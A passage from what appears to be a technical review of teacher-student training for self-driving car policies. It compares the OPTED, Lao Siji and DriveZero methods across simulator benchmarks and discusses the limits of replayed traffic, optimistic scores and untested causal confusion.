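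The improvement was largest in right turns (0.38) and left turns (0.30), where the policy had often left its route. Braking did not improve. Each version hit a vehicle in front in about 15 scenes, and without the speed limit that number rose to 76. This is unsurprising, since the teacher's corrections never include slowing down.

Lao Siji scored far higher than OPTED on a similar set of AlpaSim scenes, but the two started from different policies and used different software to control the car. The gap in their scores therefore does not show that a steering curve is a better teacher than reinforcement learning.

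### A teacher for recorded frames only

*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi, uses a strong teacher to train a student that does no driving during training. This teacher also learned by reinforcement learning without images. In each recorded frame, it starts at the human car's position and drives on for a few seconds. The camera-based student learns to predict this path from the recorded images, so it never enters a simulator during training.

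On NAVSIM, a student trained only on the teacher's paths scored 93.6, no better than the 93.9 of one trained on human paths. The score rose to 94.4 when the teacher also supplied paths for other routes from the same frame, which a recording of a human drive doesn't contain. *Learning by Cheating* similarly gained from labels for every navigation command.

HUGSIM is a more demanding test because the policy has to drive in closed loop. *DriveZero*'s student scored 39.4 after training on recorded frames alone. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes outside the usual range of driving raised its score to 46.6. Lao Siji, which had not trained on HUGSIM either, scored 46.0. The two papers' results seem comparable, since both list UniAD's score as 32.7.

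A student that never drove during training therefore did as well as one that practised on its own mistakes, so a high closed-loop score is not evidence that on-policy labelling produced it. The result doesn't show that on-policy labels are useless, because the two systems differ in almost everything else and *DriveZero* did not test whether letting its student drive would have helped. The extra scenes may have given some of the same benefit as on-policy labels. On a NAVSIM test that moves the car away from its recorded position, they raised the score from 60.8 to 69.1, while the score from the original positions fell slightly.

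Xiaomi has used the teacher to drive on a crowded urban road, with separate software detecting other vehicles and building the map. The drive did not use the camera-based student, and the report describes it as a demonstration and gives no figures.

### Traffic that never reacts

In AlpaSim, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, so the scoring ignores such collisions. The policy also can't learn that a driver might let it merge, or that it has forced someone to brake. OPTED's teacher plans its labels in the same replayed traffic.

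Gao and colleagues made the car stop wherever the human had stopped, and for as long, but the score did not measurably improve. The scoring ignores traffic lights, so stopping for a red light does not raise the score, and if the car then sets off slightly late, the replayed car behind hits it.

The simulated images also limit how far a student can stray from the recorded path. AlpaSim's images get worse away from that path, which is why a drive fails once the car is 4 metres to one side. This leaves room to correct a car that is half a metre off centre, but not one that has taken the wrong exit. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) avoids this limit by correcting a camera-based policy in CARLA, which can render the view from any position. However, the method does not apply directly to real recordings, and its expert still assumes for a short time that nobody reacts to the car.

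Some of the scores are probably a little optimistic. Gao and colleagues chose their training method, speed rules and competition entry using the same 433 scenes that produced the 0.907. The entry came third on the competition's private scenes, so the improvement extends beyond the development scenes. On another benchmark, Odyssey, Lao Siji's score rose from 11.2 to 49.4, but 68 of the 100 routes came from recordings also used in its training. Neither OPTED nor Lao Siji reports results from a real car.

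Neither study tests for causal confusion. LTFv6 receives its own speed and acceleration, and Lao Siji also receives its last four positions. Earlier policies learned from such inputs to repeat their previous actions, but neither study changes one of these inputs while keeping the scene the same.

Both teachers are particularly poorly suited to correcting the car that keeps braking at a green light. The inputs described for OPTED's teacher do not include traffic lights, and its reward does not penalize running a red light. Lao Siji's teacher gives no label to a car moving slower than 2 metres per second, so a stationary car never receives "go" as a correction. In scenes that begin at a stop line, the five rounds raised Lao Siji's score by 0.05, too little to distinguish from chance.
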